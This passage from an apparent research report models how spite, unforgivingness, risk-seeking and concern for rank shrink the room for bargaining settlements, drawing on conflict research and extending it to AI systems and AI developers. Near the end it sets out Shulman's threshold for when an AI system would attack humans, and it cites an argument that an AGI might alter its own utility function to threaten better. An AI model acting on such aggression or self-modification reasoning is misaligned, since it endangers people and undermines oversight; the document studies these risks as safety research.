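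Retaliating against a stranger one will never meet again is better evidence of vengefulness, because it can't win better treatment from that stranger. Macé and colleagues cite a review of revenge research which reports that people do this in economic games. The review also reports that people setting a punishment attend more to whether it matches the offence than to whether it will deter. The avenger may still be trying to impress onlookers or protect the stranger's next victim, but neither aim makes sense if nobody, including the stranger, can ever learn that the stranger's loss was a punishment. Someone who still gives something up to punish the stranger wants the harm itself or is acting out of habit. If the same person does nothing when the stranger causes them an equal loss by accident, vengefulness is a good explanation and envy is unlikely.

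Self-interest alone can lead a competitor to sabotage a rival in a winner-take-all race. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the odds are even, and sabotage would raise the saboteur's chance of winning to 60 percent. The saboteur's expected winnings would rise by 10 and the rival's would fall by 10, so a self-interested competitor would pay up to 10 for the sabotage. A spiteful one, who values each unit of the rival's loss at σ, would pay up to 10 + 10σ. A competitor who pays 13 therefore has a σ of at least 0.3, unless it has misjudged the odds. Attacking a rival who has already dropped out is stronger evidence of spite, since it does nothing for the attacker's own chances or rank.

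Chess moves give no information about σ. If the winner gets 1, the loser 0, and each player half for a draw, the opponent's score is always 1 minus one's own. A player with own score x therefore has a utility of x − σ(1 − x) = (1 + σ)x − σ, which rises with x for any σ above −1, so spiteful, self-interested and mildly benevolent players will all choose the same moves. To learn about σ, an experimenter has to change the game so that both players can gain, or let the winner pay to destroy some of the loser's prize money once the result is final. An AI system that plays ruthlessly at chess but leaves the loser's money alone shows no sign of spite. If it spends money to destroy the loser's, and keeps acting similarly in settings unlike its training, it begins to meet Taylor's standard for having the preference.

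## How spite narrows the room for a settlement

Peace spares both sides the losses of fighting. A spiteful side wants to avoid its own losses but would like its rival to suffer some, so it gains less from a given settlement than a self-interested side would. It therefore demands a larger share.

### The settlement range with spite

Sides A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If they settle, A gets x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins the whole prize with probability p, but A loses a and B loses b from the fighting itself, whoever wins. A therefore expects p − a from fighting, and B expects 1 − p − b. Without spite, A accepts any x above p − a and B accepts any x below p + b, so the settlement range is a + b wide.

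Now give A a spite coefficient of σA (own calculation). Settling is worth x − σA(1 − x) to A, and fighting is worth (p − a) − σA(1 − p − b). Rearranging, A prefers to settle if

x > p − (a − σA·b) / (1 + σA)

The same steps for B, with a coefficient of σB, show that B prefers to settle if

x < p + (b − σB·a) / (1 + σB)

The width of the range is the difference between these limits:

width = (a + b)(1 − σA·σB) / ((1 + σA)(1 + σB))

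The table uses even odds and costs of 0.1 each, the same stakes as in Goldstein's illustration of the bargaining model.

| σA | σB | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

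The range vanishes only when σA × σB reaches 1. In the last row, A's utility is its own payoff minus twice B's, and B's utility is its own payoff minus half of A's. B's utility is then exactly −1/2 times A's, so the dispute is zero-sum and the two sides have nothing to negotiate. When the product is below 1, some settlement is always better for both sides than war. Even if each side has a σ of 0.9, the range is about 0.01 wide, so moderate spite alone does not make war unavoidable.

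The limiting case is pure spite, in which, as Clifton describes it, an agent behaves as though it were minimising another agent's utility. As σA grows without limit, the least A will accept rises towards p + b, or 0.60 in the example. At that division, B gets what it could expect from fighting. A refuses anything that leaves B better off than war would, and B refuses anything that leaves it worse off, so no settlement remains that both prefer to war.

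The width of the range depends only on the total cost of fighting, but its location depends on how much of that cost each side bears. Suppose A's cost, a, is 0.02 and B's cost, b, is 0.18. With no spite, the range runs from 0.48 to 0.68. If σA is 0.5, it runs from about 0.55 to 0.68, so A refuses an even split even though it has a 50% chance of winning. As in the burning example, A would rather fight than take a share equal to its probability of winning whenever σA is greater than a/b.

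### Hatred in published bargaining models

*Ceasefires as bargaining instruments in intrastate conflicts* (Sticher 2021) derives the same two limits for a civil war. Its spite coefficient is the rate at which people would trade their own group's welfare for a reduction in the enemy's. Every settlement contains concessions, which people who hate the enemy see as rewarding the enemy.

Sticher also separates leaders from the people they answer to. A leader who feels no hatred may still have to act on the hatred of voters or commanders. Sticher therefore multiplies the supporters' σ by the leader's sensitivity to them, which ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the typical supporter on each side has a σ of 1. If both leaders must put the settlement to a referendum, their sensitivity is 1 and the range is empty. If both have a sensitivity of 0.5, they bargain as if their own σ were 0.5, and the range in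 the example is 0.07 wide (own calculation).

The case study is the 2012–2016 talks between the Colombian government and the FARC, the country's largest guerrilla group. Most Colombians wanted a peaceful end to the war but disliked the concessions needed to get one. Sticher reports a survey experiment that asked people in areas affected by the fighting about giving those areas more political representation. They were less willing to accept this if they heard that the FARC had endorsed it, even though they stood to benefit. Spite would explain this, but some respondents may have taken the FARC's support as a sign that the proposal had a hidden drawback.

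Voters then narrowly rejected the peace agreement in a plebiscite. Opposition was particularly high in cities that had largely escaped the war. This fits the model, in which people who lose little from fighting demand more to stop it. Low turnout, a hurricane and the objections of some church leaders also affected the result. President Santos took a revised agreement to Congress instead of holding another vote. In the model's terms, this made him less sensitive to voters' hatred but did not reduce it.

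Both the derivation above and Sticher's model treat the costs of fighting as fixed, but people who want to hurt each other may also fight harder. *Evolutionary determinants of war* (Konrad and Morath, 2013) allows for this. In its model, two players either accept a proposed division of a prize or fight over it, each choosing how much to spend on the fight. They belong to a small population in which a strategy spreads if it does better than the alternatives, so a strategy can succeed by making a rival do worse. In a population of n, this works like spite of σ = 1/(n − 1) towards the opponent.

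Two equally strong, self-interested players would each accept any share above a quarter of the prize, and each would spend a quarter of it if they fought. In a population of four, both figures rise to a third. In a population of two, players accept only an even split, and a fight uses up the whole prize. Higher spending makes peace more valuable, which partly offsets the effect of spite. But the range of splits that both players would accept still shrinks, from 1/2 of the prize to 1/3 in the population of four and to a single point in the population of two.

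### Why a narrow range is dangerous

Two sides that know the odds and trust each other need only one acceptable division, so a narrow range would work as well as a wide one. Clifton argues that a narrow range is dangerous when the ordinary causes of war are also present. A slight change to the example shows how little it can take in that case to prevent a settlement if both sides have a σ of 0.5 (own calculation).

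Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 55 percent, while B puts A's chance at 45 percent. Without spite, A accepts any share above 0.45 and B will let it have up to 0.55, so they can settle despite the disagreement. With spite, A wants at least 0.52 and B will let it have at most 0.48, so they cannot settle. Two self-interested sides can settle as long as their estimates differ by less than 20 percentage points, but for the spiteful sides the limit is just under 7.

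Or suppose they agree on the odds and on an even split, but A expects B to cheat and take an extra 0.05. A self-interested A would accept this, because 0.45 is better than the 0.40 it expects from war. A spiteful A needs at least 0.47, so it fights.

Spite also makes it harder to share a prize made of indivisible parts. Say the prize is ten equal provinces that can't be split, and A has a 55 percent chance of winning. Self-interested sides could agree to give A five or six provinces. The spiteful sides would both accept only a share for A between 5.17 and 5.83 provinces. No whole number falls in that range, so they would have to make up the difference in money.

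### A demand made under uncertainty

In those cases the range of possible settlements disappears. Even when a settlement is available, spite can cause a war if one side has to guess how much the other will concede.

Suppose A makes a final demand, which B can accept or answer by fighting. Both know that A's cost of fighting is 0.1. Only B knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. B is not spiteful, and A has a spite coefficient of σ. A demands p + d, where p is its probability of winning and d is what it asks for beyond that. B accepts if its cost is greater than d, so it fights with probability d/0.2.

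Measured from what A would get by settling at exactly p, A's expected utility is

[(1 + σ)d(0.2 − d) − 0.1d + σd²/2] / 0.2

The first term is what A gains when B accepts, the second is A's own cost of fighting, and the third is A's satisfaction at B's costs. The expression is highest when

d = (0.2(1 + σ) − 0.1) / (2 + σ)

The next table gives the results for even odds, with payoffs in material terms (own calculation).

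| A's σ | A's demand | Chance of a fight | A's expected payoff | B's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 25% | 0.513 | 0.456 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 40% | 0.508 | 0.436 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 50% | 0.500 | 0.425 |

A's spite makes both sides materially poorer, though B loses more than A does. As σ grows without limit, d approaches 0.2 and a fight becomes certain.

A spiteful A demands more than a self-interested one would. Suppose that A is considering raising its demand from 0.55 to 0.56, which would lower the chance that B accepts from 75 to 70 percent. A self-interested A would gain 0.01 in the 70 percent of cases where B still accepts, for an expected gain of 0.007. In the 5 percent of cases where B would accept only the lower demand, A would get a war worth 0.40 instead of a settlement worth 0.55, for an expected loss of 0.0075. The loss is larger than the gain, so A doesn't raise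 its demand. For an A with a σ of 0.5, the extra 0.01 is worth 0.015, because it also comes out of B's share. The expected gain rises to 0.0105, the expected loss hardly changes, and A raises its demand.

A spiteful A risks a higher demand because it enjoys imposing a harsh settlement when the demand succeeds. Macé and colleagues describe two other ways in which spite encourages conflict. A spiteful agent minds the destruction less because its counterpart suffers too, and it finds victory more rewarding because its counterpart ends up with less. Neither explains the higher demand here, because a slightly higher demand only drives Bs into war if they were nearly indifferent between settling and fighting. Those Bs do about as badly either way, so A gets almost no extra satisfaction from fighting them.

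### When spite deters

Now suppose that B is spiteful and A is self-interested and knows B's σ. If B's σ is 0.5 and A still demands 0.55, the chance of a fight rises from 25 to 62.5 percent. But A does better by lowering its demand to 0.50, which brings the chance back to 25 percent. If B's σ is 1, A lowers its demand to 0.475, and the chance is again 25 percent. As long as A can lower its demand far enough, B's σ does not affect the chance of a fight, even if B's costs follow some other distribution (own calculation).

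B's spite therefore causes no extra fighting here, but it does get B a better settlement. With a σ of 0.5, B's expected material payoff rises from 0.456 to 0.494, and A's falls from 0.513 to 0.475. Spite lowers a side's material payoff when that side makes the demand, but raises it when that side receives one.

This result fits a remark by Macé and colleagues that spite does not by definition increase the expected losses from conflict. They also warn that making an aligned AI system (one that pursues what its developers intend) less spiteful could lead misaligned competitors to offer it worse deals. They expect this effect to be fairly small, since competitors may not know how spiteful the system is or may have already committed to a policy. Sticher makes a similar point about leaders, who may win concessions by showing that their supporters would reject anything less.

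Deterrence fails if the side making the demand resents conceding. If A and B both have a σ of 0.5 and A knows it, A lowers its demand from 0.58 to 0.53, but the chance of a fight rises from 40 to 50 percent (own calculation). A could make a fight less likely by demanding even less, but it dislikes what B would gain.

Bargaining can also fail if A doesn't know whether B is spiteful. Suppose A knows that B's cost of war is 0.1, but not whether B's σ is 0 or 0.5. An unspiteful B will let A have up to 0.60, and a spiteful B up to 0.533. A self-interested A can demand 0.533 and be sure of getting it, or demand 0.60 and risk a war worth 0.40 to A. If q is the probability that B is spiteful, the higher demand is worth 0.60 − 0.20q on average, so A prefers it when q is below one third. At q = 0.3, A demands 0.60 and war follows 30 percent of the time, while at q = 0.4, A demands 0.533 and there is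 no war (own calculation).

Spite is therefore most dangerous in this example when it is real but A thinks it fairly unlikely. A moderates its demand when it thinks spite is likely enough, so even an unspiteful B has a reason to feign hatred. But if unspiteful sides often do this, A learns little from even a sincere show of hatred. Fearon found the same difficulty with claims about military strength.

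Little and Zeitzoff (2017), in *A Bargaining Theory of Conflict with Evolutionary Preferences*, find a similar trade-off when preferences can evolve. In their model, being "irrationally" tough leads to better bargains but also to more inefficient conflict. Which effect is larger depends on how well others can recognise toughness and how willing they are to give way to it.

### Spite between potential allies

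Macé and colleagues suggest that spite could also make aligned AI systems less likely to form alliances that would deter misaligned systems. Such alliances could matter a lot to people, because misaligned systems may ignore human preferences whether or not they fight each other.

An alliance is a bargain too, so the same arithmetic applies. Suppose that two aligned systems, X and Y, could each secure 0.2 of the available resources alone but 0.6 together. The extra 0.2 plays the same role as the costs that a settlement saves. Without spite, each would accept any share above 0.2, so X's share can be anything between 0.2 and 0.4. If each has a σ of 0.5 towards the other, X's share must lie between 0.27 and 0.33 (own calculation). They can still form the alliance, but the range is now narrow enough that a dispute about which of them contributes more could prevent it.

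This assumes that X and Y don't care what happens to the misaligned system, Z. Suppose instead that they have the same σ towards everyone, and that the alliance's extra 0.2 comes out of Z's share. X's satisfaction at Z's losses then offsets its displeasure at Y's gains, so the range returns to its full width. Generalised spite may therefore do little harm to an alliance against a common enemy. The argument that spite narrows the range is stronger if the potential allies have a particular quarrel, such as one over an old wrong, or belong to states that hate each other.

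### What these models leave out

The least realistic assumption in the private-information example is that A can make only one demand. A state whose demand is refused can usually make another offer, and it isn't obvious why it would choose an inefficient war instead. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, show that when states can exchange offers and counteroffers, there are equilibria in which they reach a peaceful agreement, provided the dissatisfied state isn't too impatient. The 25 percent chance of war without spite therefore partly results from limiting A to one demand. Comparing the results for different values of σ is more informative than any single percentage.

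The formulas also assume that utility changes at a constant rate with each side's payoff, so there is nothing to gain from settling half of a dispute and leaving the rest. Sticher cites work by Kydd (2019) in which ill will can block a full agreement but, for some utility functions, still leave room for a partial one.

Holding σ fixed is probably the most serious simplification, because fighting can create hatred. In the standard account, a war helps the two sides agree on the odds, which should eventually make a settlement possible. If σ rises at the same time, the range of settlements both sides would accept may shrink as quickly as their disagreement.

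The Colombian polls offer some evidence of this. In April 2015, the FARC killed eleven soldiers during a ceasefire it had declared itself. Support for dialogue with the guerrillas fell from 69 percent in February to 52 percent in April, the largest drop during the public talks, and reached 45 percent in June as the fighting escalated. It recovered to 54 percent in August, after a new ceasefire. Sticher attributes the fall to a stronger wish to see the FARC punished, though Colombians may also have stopped trusting it to keep an agreement. The polls can't separate the two explanations.

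## Unforgivingness: refusing to settle after a breach or a rejected demand

Colombians' support for peace talks fell after the FARC broke its own ceasefire, but it partly recovered within months. Some agents might never resume negotiations. Clifton's unforgiving agent is an extreme case, since it would rather punish its counterpart indefinitely than accept any settlement but its preferred one. The case is still useful to study because a long grudge has the same effects while it lasts.

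### Commitments that nobody chose

In the earlier dispute, with even odds and costs of 0.1 each, any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 of the prize is better for both sides than fighting. But if each side refuses to accept less than 0.55, the demands add up to 1.10 and no division can meet both. They fight and expect 0.40 each, although an even split would give each of them 0.50. Higher costs of war don't help, because they widen the range of splits that are better than fighting but don't change either demand.

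Clifton points out that two such agents behave as though they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to. Parties that choose their commitments can guard against conflict by adding a fallback, such as a promise to try another bargaining procedure if their demands clash. Safe Pareto improvements are one proposal of this kind. An unforgiving agent has no reason to accept a fallback, because it prefers punishment to anything the fallback would produce.

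This war is therefore not costly conflict in Clifton's sense. Neither side would prefer an even split to fighting, so no settlement exists that both prefer. The fighting still destroys a fifth of the prize, which is a loss to anyone who depended on it.

An unforgiving side can still do well against a flexible one. If only A is unforgiving, B will take 0.45, because war would leave it with 0.40, and A gets its 0.55. This is a game of Chicken in which holding out means daring. Suppose that agents meet in random pairs and that two flexible agents split the prize evenly. Unforgiving agents then get higher material payoffs than flexible ones as long as they make up less than half of the population. At exactly half, both types average 0.475 and a quarter of all meetings end in war, compared with an average of 0.50 in a population with no unforgiving agents (own calculation). Clifton cites a bargaining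 model by Abreu and Sethi (2003) in which a minority of unforgiving agents can persist under evolution if being more rational carries a penalty.

An AI system might make itself unforgiving on purpose. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) argues that an AGI could have reason to change its own utility function so that it can bargain, threaten or resist blackmail better. The change helps only if other agents can at least partly observe it. Like any other commitment, it is also a gamble, because it works against a rival that is still willing to give way but fails against one that has made the same commitment.

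### Spite, vengeance and bluff

Strong spite can lead a side to refuse the same offers. With the odds and costs above, a side with a σ of 3 also turns down anything below 0.55. But a spiteful side accepts less when its own cost of fighting rises. If that cost goes from 0.1 to 0.3, its minimum falls to 0.50, while an unforgiving side still insists on 0.55 (own calculation).

Unlike a vengeful agent, an unforgiving one needs no grievance and may refuse to settle just because its counterpart rejected its demand. A vengeful agent may eventually decide that it has retaliated enough, and then it can make peace. The worst case is an agent with both dispositions, which has a grievance and never considers it settled.

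Some negotiators only pretend to be unwilling to settle. In a well-known model by Abreu and Gul (2000), each bargainer might be an obstinate type that never lowers its demand. Flexible bargainers imitate this type and hold out, hoping that the other side will give in first. They eventually concede, but until then their counterparts can't tell them from truly obstinate bargainers.

### Grim trigger

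A player can also refuse to forgive as a matter of strategy. Someone who plays grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, and then defects forever. A player can adopt this strategy without any wish to punish.

Suppose that two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma from the earlier table, with its payoffs of 3 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one defects. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a point in the next round, and it can also stand for the chance that there will be a next round. Against grim trigger, cooperating forever is worth

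3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A player who defects gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which means δ must be at least 0.5. Two grim players who care that much about the future will cooperate, and neither has to carry out the threat.

A threat to defect forever after a breach is credible only if the players would want to carry it out. Suppose that δ is 0.9 and somebody defects. From then on, mutual defection is worth 10 to each player and a fresh start is worth 30, so two self-interested players who can talk to each other have good reason to drop the matter. But a player who expects immediate forgiveness gains 2 by defecting and loses nothing later, so the threat is empty. An unforgiving player would rather punish, and a rival who knows this will believe the threat. For the same reason,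 the unforgiving player won't withdraw the threat when punishing turns out to be a mistake.

### When players slip

Grim trigger does badly when players make mistakes. If each player has a 1 percent chance in each round of doing the opposite of what they intended, the chance that neither has slipped after 50 rounds is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In the other 63 percent of cases, the players are punishing each other over a mistake.

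A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. This strategy doesn't lead to permanent defection, but if both players use it, one accidental defection can start a feud. The victim defects in the next round, the other player defects in the round after that, and they keep taking turns until another mistake changes the pattern.

Generous tit-for-tat, which Nowak and Sigmund described in 1992, ends these feuds by sometimes answering a defection with cooperation. Frozen Evolution, a text on evolutionary biology, gives the probability of this as 30 percent. With the payoffs here, a rival who defects once gains 2, then loses 3 in the next round unless the generous player forgives. The average loss is 3(1 − f), where f is the probability of forgiveness. Even for a very patient rival, that loss cancels the gain only if f is at most 1/3, so forgiving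 more often would make defection profitable.

The table shows the average payoff per round when both players use the same strategy and each slips 1 percent of the time (own calculation).

| Both players use | First 50 rounds | Long run |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | 2.28 | 1.03 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2.77 | 2.25 |
| Generous tit-for-tat, f = 1/3 | 2.97 | 2.97 |

Generous players do worse than grim ones against a rival who always defects, averaging about 0.67 per round compared with about 1. This may be why generous players can't get started by themselves. In Discover's account of Nowak and Sigmund's research, generous cooperation needed help from less generous players, who later disappeared.

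### What people do when they can't be sure

*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, tested this with 384 participants at a Harvard laboratory. Participants played a series of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, each with a new anonymous partner. After each round the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, so games averaged about eight rounds. In the main treatments, the computer reversed each choice with a probability of 1/8. Participants learned when it had reversed their own choice but not when it had reversed their partner's, so they could not tell whether a partner had defected on purpose or by accident.

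The experimenters distinguish leniency (not retaliating against a first defection) from forgiveness (returning to cooperation after punishing). The table shows the rates for the version in which cooperating gave the partner four times what it cost the cooperator.

| Chance of a reversed choice | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 66% | 32% |

People were more lenient when accidents were possible, although the difference between no accidents and the highest accident rate was only marginally significant. Many said afterwards that they had assumed a partner's first defection was an error. FORRT's replication atlas lists one attempt to repeat *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, by Camerer and colleagues (2016), which succeeded.

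This is roughly what McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak would predict in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness*. They argue that humans evolved a desire for revenge because it deters exploitation, and a capacity for forgiveness because revenge can destroy valuable relationships. On their account, people forgive more readily when the offender is less likely to exploit them again and when the relationship is still worth more to them. Accidental harm matters less because it reveals little about how much the offender cares about the victim. In the noisy treatments of Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment, forgiveness also rose with the value of the relationship, from 15–18 percent when cooperating gave the partner 1.5 or 2 times what it cost to 32–33 percent when it gave 2.5 or 4 times.

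Many participants were slow to anger but then did not forgive. Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which strategies best explained people's choices. Plain grim trigger, which defects forever after one bad round, accounted for 4 to 14 percent of participants in the treatments with the most noise. Adding the variants that defect forever only after two or three bad rounds in a row brings the total to between 20 and 53 percent (own calculation). But "forever" here means at most the rest of an eight-round game, and the experimenters acknowledge that these shares may include people who would have relented after a longer punishment.

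Their estimates also suggest that, in the version with the highest gains from cooperation, grim trigger lost points mostly by reacting to the first defection and very little by refusing to forgive. A plain grim player could expect 24.0 points per game against the mix of strategies that people used, while a player who waited for three bad rounds and then never forgave could expect 29.2. The best strategy in use, which was to retaliate only after two defections in a row and forgive as soon as the partner cooperated, had an expected score of 29.7. I expect refusing to forgive to lose more points in a longer relationship, where there is more cooperation left to lose.

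Grim trigger is also common when there is no noise. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), in *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, had participants specify their strategies directly. Most chose always-defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger. Grim trigger's share ranged from 6 to 36 percent, depending on the payoffs and on how long the game was likely to last.

In *Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, however, Backhaus and Breitmoser (2024) reanalysed 12 experiments and concluded that cooperative players are "semi-grim", meaning that they choose partly at random. They usually cooperate after mutual cooperation, rarely after mutual defection, and some of the time after only one player cooperated. If this is right, few people hold a grudge as rigidly as grim trigger requires.

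Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had already rejected a similar, earlier argument by Breitmoser. They found that five simple strategies, including grim trigger, exactly match 84 percent of experienced play in games of more than one round. But the games in their data lasted about three rounds on average, and it isn't hard to match two or three choices exactly.

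A person can play grim trigger without having an unforgiving preference. Fudenberg and colleagues also had participants play a dictator game, in which one person decides how much money to give another. Generosity in that game did not predict leniency and did not consistently predict forgiveness. The researchers conclude that people were lenient and forgiving mainly because they expected to earn more that way. A self-interested player can likewise refuse to forgive because they expect their partner to keep defecting.

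### Are harsh threats worth it?

If players never make mistakes or misread each other, an unforgiving threat can deter defection without doing harm, because nobody has to carry it out. Even then, making the punishment endless adds little deterrence. Suppose players answer a defection with three rounds of mutual defection and then return to cooperating. A defector gains 2 now and loses 2 in each of the three rounds, so the threat works if δ + δ² + δ³ ≥ 1, which requires a δ of about 0.54. Under grim trigger, where the punishment is endless, the threat requires a δ of 0.50 (own calculation), so only players whose δ falls between those figures need endless punishment.

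The gap is wider when the temptation is larger. If the payoff to a lone defector rises from 5 to 20 and δ is 0.95, it takes 12 rounds of punishment to deter a defection. If δ is below about 0.89, even permanent punishment isn't enough. Harsh punishment therefore has some value where one breach can bring a very large gain, but so does making the breach less profitable.

A short punishment still has the renegotiation problem, since both players would gain by cutting it shorter. They can solve this by having the offender compensate the victim. For one round, the offender cooperates while the victim defects, and then both return to cooperation. The victim gets 5 in that round, more than the 3 from returning to cooperation immediately, so has no reason to waive the compensation. The offender gains 2 from the original defection and loses 3 a round later, so this deters any player with a δ of at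 least 2/3 (own calculation). A player who defected by accident can compensate the victim in the same way and resume cooperation. An unforgiving player would refuse the compensation and go on punishing.

Harsh threats may also become more frequent as they become more believable. Clifton warns that more credible commitments could lead parties to threaten more often, and that the losses from the threats they carry out could outweigh the benefit.

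### A disputed breach between AI developers

Suppose two AI developers agree to slow down, and each monitors the other's data centres for forbidden training runs. Both are honest, but each month the monitoring has a 2 percent chance of wrongly flagging each developer. The chance of at least one false alarm within two years is 1 − 0.98⁴⁸, or about 62 percent. If either developer treats the first alarm as the end of the pact, the pact will probably fail even though neither cheated.

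If they react only when the same developer is flagged two months in a row, and errors are independent, the chance falls to about 2 percent (own calculation). But a data centre that serves an unusual number of customers might look like a training run every month, and then waiting doesn't help. Waiting also gives a developer who is cheating at least one more month to do it.

The developers may also disagree about who broke the pact. Suppose the first developer's power use rises sharply. The first developer says it is serving customers, but the second doesn't believe this and resumes training. The first now thinks the second broke the pact. Each thinks the other owes compensation, so a rule that the offender pays can't settle the dispute.

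If an auditor shows that the first developer made no forbidden run, a second developer that was merely vengeful has nothing left to avenge. But an unforgiving second developer may have demanded that the first delete its newest model. An innocent developer will probably refuse, and the auditor's report then changes nothing, because the second developer is now punishing the refusal. If the first developer is equally fixed on receiving an apology and compensation, their demands are incompatible, like those of the two sides that each insisted on 0.55. Even without such preferences, each developer may now suspect that the other will never stop again, and the same suspicion can keep the firms in *Racing to Ruin* from stopping.

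The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma probably makes forgiveness look safer than it would be in an AI race. Its players start every round on equal terms, whereas a developer that secretly trains a model keeps the model, so forgiving it immediately would reward the breach. It would be better for the developer to make amends by staying paused until its rival has caught up, which would remove the advantage and let the pact continue. This works only while the rival can still respond. If one secret run would give a developer a decisive lead, the rival could no longer punish it, however unforgiving the rival was, and the pact would depend on detecting the run before it finished.

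## Risk-seeking, honour and concern for rank

Spite and unforgivingness are attitudes towards the other side. A party can also be hard to settle with because of what it wants for itself, such as a gamble on winning everything, a higher rank, or a reputation for never backing down.

### Risk-seeking

Taylor calls an AI system risk-seeking if it prefers policies that make its final amount of resources more variable. War can leave a side with nearly everything or nearly nothing, while a settlement gives it a known share. A risk-seeking side therefore has a reason to fight that a risk-neutral side lacks.

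In Goldstein's example, two sides have even odds in a fight over a prize of 1, and fighting destroys a fifth of it. A risk-neutral side will settle for anything above 0.40. For a risk-seeking side whose utility is the square of its share, the fight is worth 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.32. A certain share of x is worth x², so this side needs at least √0.32, or about 0.57. Two such sides need about 1.13, which is more than the whole prize, so no division satisfies both. The table compares this case with other attitudes to risk, assuming both sides have the same attitude (own calculation).

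| Attitude | Utility of a share x | Least each side will accept | Width of the settlement range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | √x | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Risk-neutral | x | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Mildly risk-seeking | x^1.25 | 0.46 | 0.08 |
| Strongly risk-seeking | x² | 0.57 | None |

If one side is strongly risk-seeking and the other is risk-neutral, they can still settle, but only if the risk-seeker gets a share between 0.57 and 0.60.

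Two strongly risk-seeking sides could avoid war by drawing lots for the undamaged prize. The draw is worth 0.5 × 1² = 0.50 to each side, compared with 0.32 for fighting. But the loser may still attack, as with Fearon's indivisible prizes, so the draw works only if something binds both sides to the result. Risk-seeking can therefore create a commitment problem in a dispute that the sides could otherwise have settled by dividing the prize.

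Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, applies similar reasoning to conflict between AI systems and humans. The argument compares the utility that a system expects from cooperation (C) with its utility from successful aggression (S) and failed aggression (F). If aggression succeeds with probability p, the system prefers it when

p > (C − F) / (S − F)

Suppose an AI system can get a tenth of all resources by cooperating, everything by attacking successfully, and nothing if its attack fails. A risk-neutral system attacks if its chance of success is above 10 percent. A risk-seeking system whose utility is the square of its share of resources attacks if the chance is above 1 percent, and a risk-averse system whose utility is the square root of its share attacks only if the chance is above about 32 percent (own calculation).

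Shulman suggests that, if robustly safe systems turn out to be infeasible, developers could build systems whose demands humans can satisfy with few resources. A system that gets 95 percent of its maximum utility from a tenth of the resources would attack only if it were more than 95 percent sure of winning. Shulman's later talk, *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, presents risk aversion as an option for early systems that can't yet understand what their designers want. Risk aversion gives little protection, though, if cooperation offers the system almost nothing. A system that expects humans to delete it anyway, for example, has little to lose by attacking.

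Other motives are also easy to mistake for a love of risk. In *Reputation and Status as Motives for War*, Dafoe, Renshon and Huth (2014) warn that scholars underestimate how ambiguous risk aversion becomes in crisis bargaining, where value has no unit like the dollar. For example, a state might collect four times as much in tolls from controlling a whole strait as from controlling half. It would then gamble on territory like the strongly risk-seeking side in the table, even if it were risk-neutral about money. An AI developer that is risk-neutral about money might likewise gamble for the lead if the market leader takes most of the profits.

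There is little direct evidence that a taste for risk causes conflict. In Fernández Domingos and Han's AI race experiment, participants' taste for risk did not predict their choices.

### Do states seek relative gains?

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether a state judges a deal by its own gain or by how that gain compares with its partner's. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, argues that states try above all to stop others from getting ahead of them, because a partner may later become an enemy. Grieco writes a state's utility as

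V − k(W − V)

where V is its own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. A state's k is higher towards an old adversary than towards an ally.

This is equivalent to (1 + k)V − kW, which produces the same choices as a spite coefficient of k/(1 + k). If k is 1 for both sides, the settlement range in the earlier example shrinks from 0.20 to 0.07, and if k is 4 for both, it shrinks to 0.02. The range never closes, because k/(1 + k) is always below 1 (own calculation).

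Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, replies that relative gains matter much less when there are more than two states. Suppose a trade deal gives A 2 and B 3, and A cares only about how its gain compares with the average gain of the other states. If B is the only other state, the deal is worth 2 − 3 = −1 to A, so A refuses. If there is a third state, C, which gains nothing, the deal is worth 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so A accepts. If A refuses and B makes the same deal with C instead, A does worse, with a result of 0 − 2.5 = −2.5 (own calculation). This argument assumes that A worries equally about every other state. If B is A's only serious enemy, A will compare itself mainly with B, however many other states there are.

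Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, shows that a state that cares only about its own payoff can act as if it cared about relative gains when a partner could use its gains to attack later. Suppose A and B each have a strength of 10, and will later divide a prize of 100 in proportion to their strength. A deal now would add 2 to A's wealth and strength, and 6 to B's. A's share of the later prize would fall from 50 to 100 × 12/28, or about 43. A would gain 2 and lose about 7, so it would refuse. It would accept the deal only if B gained no more than 3 (own calculation).

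We can distinguish fear of future weakness from a real concern for rank by asking what A would do if B could not turn its gains from a deal into strength. A would take the deal if it were only afraid, but might still refuse if it wanted to be ahead. Guarantees can help with the fear because it is a commitment problem, but they don't help when a state simply dislikes being second.

### Is AI leadership zero-sum?

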